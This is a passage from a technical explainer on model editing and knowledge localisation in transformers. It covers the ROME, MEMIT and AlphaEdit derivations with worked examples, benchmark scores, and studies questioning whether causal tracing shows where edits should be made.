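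At that token, restoring the outputs of a run of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another experiment, the researchers restored a state while holding the MLP layers at this token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the state at an early layer no longer helped, but restoring it at a later layer still did. The information therefore seems to pass through the MLP layers in between.

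These results give only a rough location. Restoring a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The last token of the subject was not always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" was enough for the model to recall Microsoft. Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the peak in the middle layers also depends on the use of noise.

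Based on the traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognise a subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens, so the MLP layers at "Needle" have to add the building's properties before the model has any information about which property is needed to complete the prompt.

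### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

To edit a fact, researchers also need a theory of how an MLP layer could store it. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed one in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They compared each neuron to an entry in a memory. The neuron's incoming weights are a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value, which favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) expresses the same idea as a sum, which without its constants is

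MLP output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and *v*ᵢ is its column of *W*ₒᵤₜ.

Meng and colleagues used a different version of this idea, in which the key is the whole list of activations, *k* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), and the value is the layer's whole output. The matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ, or *W* for short, turns one into the other:

*Wk* = *v*

Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described this kind of "linear associative memory" in 1972. The weight matrix *W* stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle by turning the pattern of activations for the Space Needle into an output that contributes to "Seattle", and no single neuron holds the fact. The same weights store thousands of other facts, so changing the output for one pattern can also change it for others.

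### Deriving the ROME update

ROME changes *W* in one layer so that a chosen key *k* produces a new value *v*, while the outputs for all other keys change as little as possible. Let *K* be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer already handles, and *V* a matrix of their values. The aim is to find a new matrix *W*′ that

minimises ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² subject to *W*′*k* = *v*

The double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared errors. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made *W* the best fit to the old keys and values. By the standard formula for least squares,

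*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. To include the condition *W*′*k* = *v*, they use a Lagrange multiplier, Λ, which is a vector of unknown numbers as long as *v*. The solution then has to satisfy

*W*′*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ

Write *C* for *KK*ᵀ. Subtracting the equation for *W* from the equation for *W*′ leaves

(*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of *C* gives the update:

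*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Only Λ is still unknown. Putting this *W*′ into the condition *W*′*k* = *v* gives *Wk* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = *v*, and so

Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the output for *k* changes by exactly that difference. The change to *W* is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

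Minimizing the total change in the outputs for the old keys, ‖(*W*′ − *W*)*K*‖², under the same condition gives the same formula, even if *W* isn't the best possible fit.

In practice, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has three steps:

1. *Find the key.* Run the model on "The Space Needle" after various short random texts, record the MLP activations at the last token, and average them to get *k*.
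2. *Find the value.* Leave the weights alone and adjust the layer's output at that token by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else. The result is *v*.
3. *Change the weights.* Apply the formula to *W* in one layer, which for GPT-2 XL was layer 18.

Nobody has a list of all the keys that a layer uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text. They computed the estimate once and reused it for every edit. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

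### A worked example in two dimensions

Consider a layer with two neurons and two outputs. Let *C* be the identity matrix, so that *C*⁻¹*k* is just *k*, and let

*k* = (1, 0), *Wk* = (2, 0), *v* = (0, 3)

The desired change is *v* − *Wk* = (−2, 3). Since (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = 1, Λ is also (−2, 3). For any other key *q*, the output changes by

Λ(*k*ᵀ*q*)

where *k*ᵀ*q* measures how far *q* points in the same direction as *k*.

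| Key | Share of the change it receives | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (−2, 3) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | 0.8 | (−1.6, 2.4) |

The edit gives the first subject exactly the right value and doesn't affect the unrelated one, but it also unintentionally applies 80% of the change to the similar subject. If the Space Needle and another Seattle landmark have similar keys, editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris may also change where it places the other landmark.

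The matrix *C* reduces this problem for keys that occur often. Suppose *k* is (0.8, 0.6) and *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary text uses the first neuron much more heavily than the second. With the identity matrix in place of *C*, the key (1, 0) would receive 0.8 of the change and the key (0, 1) would receive 0.6. With this *C*, the shares are about 0.21 and 1.39. Shifting the change toward the rarer direction lowers the total disturbance across ordinary text, but it can increase the disturbance to an uncommon subject.

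### Scoring an edit

An edit can succeed on the exact prompt used to make it and still be useless, so researchers also test the edited model on other questions. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define four scores, each the share of test questions the edited model passes. The table illustrates them with an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

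| Score | Example question | The model passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Success (reliability) | The Space Needle is in the city of | answers "Paris" |
| Paraphrase (generalisation) | Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle? | answers "Paris" |
| Locality (specificity) | In which city is Pike Place Market? | gives the same answer as before the edit |
| Portability | In which country is the Space Needle? | answers "France" |

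Portability tests whether the edit carries over to conclusions that follow from it. Ren and colleagues point out that many studies leave it out.

Studies also use the same name for tests of different difficulty. Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false facts called CounterFact, in which an edit succeeds if the new answer (such as "Paris") becomes more probable than the old one ("Seattle"), even if it isn't the model's first choice. Their test of locality uses about ten related subjects for each edit that share the old answer, and the model passes if that answer is still more probable than the new one. This is a harder test of side effects than a question about a random fact, because neighbouring subjects are more likely to have similar keys.

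The three CounterFact scores combine into one by a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/success + 1/paraphrase + 1/locality)

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. An editor with scores of 100, 100 and 10 has an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25.

### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL. The table shows the results in percent. "Limited fine-tuning" is ordinary training on the new fact with a cap on how much any weight can change. MEND is a separate network trained to make edits.

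| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons (Dai and colleagues) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new fact. Fine-tuning without a cap on weight changes also altered the answers for neighbouring subjects, and with a cap it often failed when the question was reworded. ROME was the only method that did well on both tests, and its combined score was 91.5 on GPT-J, which has about four times as many weights as GPT-2 XL. These were strong results for 2022, but they concern single edits to models that are now small and old.

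The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Other edits altered more than the intended fact. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. In a comparison with limited fine-tuning, 15 volunteers more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

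Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens, and found that edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had shown the largest effects. They took this as support for their account of where facts are stored, but later researchers have questioned whether tracing predicts which layer is best to edit.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge rather than as a practical way to update a model. ROME edits one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. Making the model complete "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" with "Paris" doesn't make it complete "The iconic landmark in Paris is" with "the Space Needle". ROME ties the edit to the key for "Space Needle", and the reversed sentence has a different subject and so a different key. The paper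 did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### An error in the code

For two years, the published ROME program did not quite follow the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used two different keys in the same equation: the average *k* over several random prefixes, and the key *k*₀ from the original prompt without any prefix. The program actually computed

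*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*₀)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*₀)

The formula suggests why this can be dangerous. The correct denominator is always positive because it compares a key with itself, but the program's denominator can be close to zero if the two keys differ enough. For example, if *C* is the identity, *k* = (1, 0) and *k*₀ = (0.05, 1), the denominator is 0.05, so the update is multiplied by 20. The prompt without a prefix still gets the right value, but the weights change far more than they should.

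Researchers had noticed that a few individual ROME edits made a model collapse into repeating one word, and had assumed the method was at fault. When Gupta and colleagues used the average key throughout, they no longer saw these sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the combined score was 80.2 with the corrected program and 57.5 with the original. For single edits the difference was small, 92.2 against 89.3, which helps explain why the error went unnoticed. The corrected method still degraded the model gradually as edits accumulated.

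### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME forces one key to give exactly the right value. For thousands of facts at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced this strict condition with a compromise. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the sum of the errors on old and new facts together. Let *K*₁ hold the keys of all the new facts and *V*₁ their desired values. The update is

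*W*′ = *W* + *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁

*R* contains the difference between the desired and current output for each new fact. *C*₀ plays the same role as *C* in ROME, but it is scaled by a number that the researchers choose, which determines how much weight the old facts get.

In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ as the identity, MEMIT makes only half of the desired change. The output for *k* moves from (2, 0) to (1, 1.5) instead of (0, 3), and the similar key (0.8, 0.6) receives 0.4 of the full change instead of 0.8. Giving the old facts more weight would protect them better but write the new fact less completely.

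MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, the researchers chose MLP layers 3 to 8 based on tracing. For each fact, they first find the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, then update the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. They recalculate the activations after each update because changing one layer alters the keys of the next.

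On GPT-J with 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 98.9% for success, 88.6% for paraphrase and 73.7% for locality, down from 83.5% locality before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, the same as random guessing, since these tests compare only two answers. Some of ROME's failure may come from the bug in its code, which nobody had yet reported. With fewer than about ten edits, ROME handled paraphrases better than MEMIT, probably because it imposes the new value exactly.

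MEMIT's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues add that the method doesn't cover mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time. Some ordinary facts were harder to edit than others, and the sport an athlete plays was difficult to change with every method they tested.

### AlphaEdit: keeping updates away from preserved facts

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so many edits can still erode what the model knew. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing weight changes only in directions orthogonal to the old keys.

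They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀, and calculated which directions those keys hardly ever use. A projection matrix *P* keeps the part of an update that lies in these directions and discards the rest. If the old keys don't use the remaining directions at all, then

*PK*₀ = 0, so (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

for any update Δ. The outputs for the preserved facts therefore stay the same, however large the update is. AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that best fits the new facts, with penalties for large updates and for disturbing facts that it edited earlier. The matrix *P* doesn't depend on the new facts, so researchers need to calculate it only once for each layer they edit.

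In the two-dimensional example, protecting one key changes the value of another. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is a key to preserve. The update can then use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.6, −0.8). Without the penalty for large updates, the edited key (1, 0) still gets its new value and the value for (0.8, 0.6) stays the same. But the value for (0, 1), which ROME didn't change, now changes by −1.33 times the change intended for (1, 0). If (0, 1) also needed protection, no direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has room to protect many more keys, but that room is still limited.

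The guarantee is also approximate. Real keys use nearly every direction at least a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. The proof covers only the sampled facts. Other facts are safe only if their keys use the same directions as the sampled keys.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model, in successive batches of 100.

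| Model and method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit improved every score, but by different amounts in different models. On GPT-J, MEMIT already wrote the new facts almost perfectly, and the main gain was in locality. Even with AlphaEdit, locality in Llama-3-8B fell by more than 21 points, so protecting the sampled facts did not protect all the neighbours of the edited facts.

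Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the experiment with the original code and got nearly the same success, paraphrase and locality scores. Results on newer models were more mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, success reached 91.7% but locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They also went well beyond the 3,000 edits that Fang and colleagues had tried, and performance declined after about 5,000.

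### Other ways to change an answer

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit belong to the locate-then-edit family, in which researchers identify the weights to change and calculate the change directly. Ren and colleagues describe three other families. *Learned editors*, such as KE and MEND, are separate networks trained to predict the weight change. They can make an edit in about a tenth of a second but first need hours or days of training, and MEND's performance on GPT-J was already declining rapidly at six edits. *Added parameters*, as in T-Patcher and WISE, store new facts in extra neurons or modules and leave the original weights unchanged. *External memory* keeps the facts outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a separate set of parameters, while IKE puts the new information into the prompt.

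Leaving the original weights alone may work better in practice. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a simple system that retrieved relevant text did better than every method that rewrote weights. But its success provides no evidence about where a model stores facts, because it would work equally well wherever they were stored.

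## Whether knowing where a fact is stored tells you where to edit

Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle MLP layers and found that editing those layers worked, but they compared averages over many facts. If tracing also locates individual facts, a fact traced to layer 18 should be easier to rewrite there than at layer 6.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the right answer's lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

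They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (*P*after − *P*before) / (1 − *P*before)

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9 (counting the first layer as 1), but tracing placed many facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Where tracing placed a fact made little difference to how well the edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were very slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

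Hase and colleagues also calculated how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predicted the rewrite score, using *R*², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

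One reason for caution is that ROME rarely failed, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the 0.947 presumably comes from the last layer. But tracing also did badly on a harder test, which scored edits on reworded prompts. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%.

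The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and three other editing methods. When the researchers lesioned the model by setting the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, the resulting drop in the answer's probability, like the tracing effect, had almost no correlation with the success of an edit.

### Changing the editing problem

Tracing might be more useful for deleting or strengthening a fact than for rewriting one, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the problem. The table illustrates them with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the most that tracing added to *R*², in percentage points, with any of four editing methods.

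| Problem | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

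The result for erasure is the most surprising, because one would expect a fact's location to matter most when deleting it.

Only fact forcing restored a noticeable link between tracing results and edit success, and only when the researchers edited by limited fine-tuning. The noisy input seems to be responsible, because fact amplification also aims to make "Spain" more probable but uses a normal prompt, and tracing hardly helped predict success there. Fact forcing and causal tracing both involve recovering an answer from a corrupted subject, so some agreement between them is natural. Hardly anyone would need such an edit in practice, and even for fact forcing, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

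### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 points to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 6 add 7 points to "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though layers 16 to 20 still add their points to "Seattle". An edit to a layer after 20 could do the same. An early edit could also change what the later layers receive, so that they no longer retrieve "Seattle".

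On this view, many layers can hold a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their idea, which is that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where new information enters the residual stream.

Another possibility is that each fact is stored across every layer, so an edit to any layer changes part of it. To test this, the researchers selected 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added almost nothing to predictions of edit success, raising *R*² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

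Tracing may also fail to show where a model stores a fact. As Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, restoring the residual stream at one layer brings back everything that earlier layers added to it. A large effect could therefore mean that the layer retrieved the fact, or only that it passed the fact along.

Their alternative is to move weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. Then they ran the original model but swapped in the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens:

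weights of component *c* at token *t* = fine-tuned if γ(*c*, *t*) = 1, original if γ(*c*, *t*) = 0

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the new knowledge. Using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none. (An answer counted as right if it was among the model's five most probable tokens.)

In some cases, the model could use either of two routes alone. It could add the information while reading the actor's name, or retrieve it just before answering, from a representation of the name that didn't contain it. Nief and colleagues traced the late retrieval to attention and to the MLP layers near the end of the model. If facts from the original training also have two routes, there is no single location for tracing to find. However, these models learned the facts during brief fine-tuning, and facts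 from the original training may work differently.

### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues made a much more specific claim about location. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), they argued that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on a handful of MLP neurons, mostly in the top layers of BERT. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe how the search works. Each neuron gets a score for each prompt:

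score = *a* × (average of d*P*/d*a* as the activation rises from 0 to *a*)

Here *a* is the neuron's normal activation and *P* is the probability of the right answer. Averaging the gradient avoids a weakness of attribution patching, which uses the gradient only at one point. If the output equals the activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero, but the average from 0 to 3 is ⅓. The score is then 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is exactly how much the output would drop if the neuron were silenced. Knowledge neurons are therefore the ones whose silencing would reduce *P* the most.

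Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of a fact, adjusting the threshold until two to five remained. When they silenced these neurons, the right answer became less probable while other answers hardly changed.

Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model has to choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and silencing that neuron made "two", "both" and "several" less probable as well. By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, grammar was about as localised as facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

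They suggest that one mechanism may handle both, but sharing layers is weak evidence for that. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for grammar and for reasoning are mostly different, although they sit in the same layers.

Their other findings are more damaging to the idea of knowledge neurons:

- *Silencing the neurons rarely changed the answer.* Probabilities shifted, but at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between singular and plural flipped. For facts, they cite tests by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.
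- *The plural neuron does not follow the rules of grammar.* Silencing it also made "scattered" less probable. "Scattered rioting" is perfectly good English, but "scattered" usually comes before a plural noun. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together.

Niu and colleagues found similar limits in ROME, whose edits work in only one direction. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still completed "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". An edit that made the model name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache had no effect when the prompt used "tooth pain" instead. They conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of wording, which don't count as knowledge.

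The evidence about "scattered" supports this for that neuron. The evidence from ROME is less clear, because stored information can be retrievable in only one direction. A printed phone book gives a number for every name, but correcting one entry doesn't change a separate list sorted by number. The failed edits show that ROME did not change some of the places or forms in which the model holds the fact. Lesioning a few neurons may also leave an answer unchanged because other components hold the same information. Both findings are evidence against the claim that a fact is stored in a few neurons, but not against the claim that MLP weights store facts.

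### The best possible edit at a random location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined this inference using truthfulness, a broad behaviour, instead of a single fact. They started from an existing method called inference-time intervention, which they applied to Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads:

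1. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell truthful answers from false ones using only that head's output.
2. Choose the 16 heads whose classifiers do best.
3. While the model writes, add to each chosen head's output a vector that points from false answers towards truthful ones.

This made the model's answers to trick questions more truthful. Applying the same procedure to 16 random heads worked far less well and often had no effect. By the usual reasoning, this is good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

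However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. A head with a poor classifier also gets a poor vector, so the random heads may have failed only because their edits were bad. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained the edits directly, on pairs of truthful and false answers, to make the truthful ones more probable. Each edit added this to the residual stream:

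(*a*ᵀ*o*) × (sum of *W*ₕ*b*ₕ over the chosen heads)

Here *o* is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and *W*ₕ is the matrix that carries head *h*'s output into the stream. Training sets *a* and *b*. The vector *b* determines what the edit adds at the chosen heads, and *a* determines how strongly.

With these edits, training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training every head in the model. But training 16 random heads often worked just as well. The apparent advantage of the selected heads had come mostly from the weaker editing method.

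Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, training that head alone worked as well as training the full set of heads, and none of the five had a good classifier. Since five different heads each worked, truthfulness is unlikely to be located in any one of them.

These single-head edits can use information from all 32 heads in the layer, because the formula restricts *b* to the chosen head but lets *a* read every head's output. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that the usual inference is unsafe. ROME also scores above 96% at nearly every layer of GPT-J, which looks like the same phenomenon. A successful edit supports a claim about location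 only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere do worse.

### Circuits that move during training

Editing by fine-tuning has a further problem, because the components that matter may change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. At each stage of training, they estimated every connection's effect on a task, then added up how much those effects had changed since the start. Circuits changed considerably, even for a task the model already did well. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers.

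They then compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its ability to answer science questions. They updated either all the weights, only the 800 weight matrices that mattered most for arithmetic before training, or 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both restricted updates worked better than the full one, but the selected matrices had no real advantage over the random ones. The benefit came from changing fewer weights, but without the random control, researchers would have credited it to localisation.

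Chen and colleagues think localisation looks more successful in research on editing and unlearning because that research mostly concerns factual knowledge, which depends on the slower-moving MLP layers. To test this, they made a model forget either hazardous biology or how to continue a repeated sequence. The table shows accuracy afterwards.

| Task to forget | Weights updated | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on science questions |
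|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Selected | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Repeated sequences | Selected | 4.5% | 36.7% |
| Repeated sequences | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |

The selected weights had a larger advantage for biology, as predicted, but it was only about two points. One knowledge task and one skill are also too few to establish a general difference.

Localisation clearly helped with arithmetic when it used a model that had already finished the training to select which weights to train. This can't serve as a shortcut, because it requires doing the full training first, but it suggests that some weights are better to train than others. Examining the model before that training may not reveal which ones.

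### Kinds of learning other than facts

The best place to make a change also depends on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of new material: words, facts, rules of behaviour, causal rules and procedures. They froze the model and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, in the early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. They measured whether the model learned the material, could use it in new situations, and avoided using it where it didn't apply.

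Adapters in the early layers taught the model new words almost as well as adapters in every layer (97.2% against 99.7%). The model was much better at not applying the words in the wrong place (68.0% against 39.7%), but much worse at using them in new situations. When the researchers trained only one region, causal rules and procedures carried over to new situations best from the middle layers. For rules of behaviour, late layers were better for learning what to do, and middle layers were better for learning when not to do it.

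For facts, late layers were the best single region and early layers the worst. Late adapters reached 52.1% on direct questions and 63.1% on new ones, compared with 32.4% and 20.4% for early adapters. Late layers also beat early ones on new questions in all four other models tested. Yet ROME and MEMIT work well in the early-to-middle layers. The methods differ in many ways. For example, ROME overwrites an old fact with one calculated change, while these adapters learned new facts from repeated examples. A good layer for one editing method may therefore be a poor one for another.

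Knowing where a fact is stored in one model may also be a poor guide to where to edit another. Differences between models explained 34.2% of the variation in these patterns, while the kind of learning explained 25.0%. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading the patterns as evidence of separate modules.

### Involvement, storage and the place to intervene

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. A component is *causally involved* in an answer if the answer depends on what it does during a run. It *stores* a fact if its weights contain the information, so that copying them into a model that lacks the fact supplies it. It is the *best place to intervene* if changing it alters the answer most reliably and with the least harm. Tracing and ablation test involvement, weight transplants test storage, and only a comparison of actual edits can identify the best place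 to intervene.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested all three in models that take both pictures and text. They wanted a model to forget personal facts about certain people, such as where they live, without forgetting other people or losing its ability to describe a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tracing showed effects in both MLP and attention layers. They then moved weights from a model that could answer questions about the people into one that couldn't. Moving only the MLP weights transferred about 80% as much knowledge as moving both kinds, and moving only the attention weights transferred 58%, so what the two store overlaps. The weights that most affected answers about personal facts overlapped least with those that most affected answers to visual questions in the MLP layers of the language part of the model.

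This pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to forget, updating different sets of layers.

| Layers updated | Correct about people to forget | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| All language layers | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLP, largest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP, medium tracing effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLP, smallest tracing effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
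| MLP, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, largest tracing effects | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Localisation did help in this case. Updating the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects gave the best combination of forgetting unwanted knowledge and retaining the rest. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them removed little of the unwanted knowledge, so a strong tracing effect alone would have been a poor guide to where to edit.

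The comparison with random layers is less convincing than it looks. A score of 0.7% for everybody means the update wrecked the model, and a gentler update to the same layers might have done much better. A fairer test would stop each update once it had caused the same amount of forgetting. Ko and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The models had learned about these people from tidy invented profiles, and that knowledge may be easier to locate than facts repeated all over the web.

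Their result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who found that the choice of layer matters a lot but that tracing an individual fact doesn't show which layer to choose. Ko and colleagues chose one set of layers from average effects and used it for everyone. Meng and colleagues had also relied on averages when they chose to edit MLP layers at the subject's last token, which works better on average than editing at other tokens. Tracing can therefore suggest where to try editing, but an engineer still has to compare edits there with equally careful edits elsewhere.

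## What edits fail to change and what they damage

Even after an edit in the best available place, a model may give the new answer to one question but keep the old answers to others that depend on it. It may also lose abilities unrelated to the edited fact. Both failures are evidence about how separately a model stores its facts.

### Edits that don't spread

Someone who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also conclude that it is in France, that visitors pay in euros, and that Seattle has lost a landmark. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and the portability score measures how many of them an edited model gets right.

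Ren and colleagues found that most edits did badly on questions about the consequences of the new fact. They used AlphaEdit to make every edit in ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, one after another in Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the original questions and 55.5% of reworded ones, but answered only 8.6% of the questions about consequences correctly.

They also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table compares two editors with SCR, a retrieval system that keeps new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. All scores are percentages.

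| Method | Original question | Reworded | Unrelated | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, in sequence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, in sequence | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
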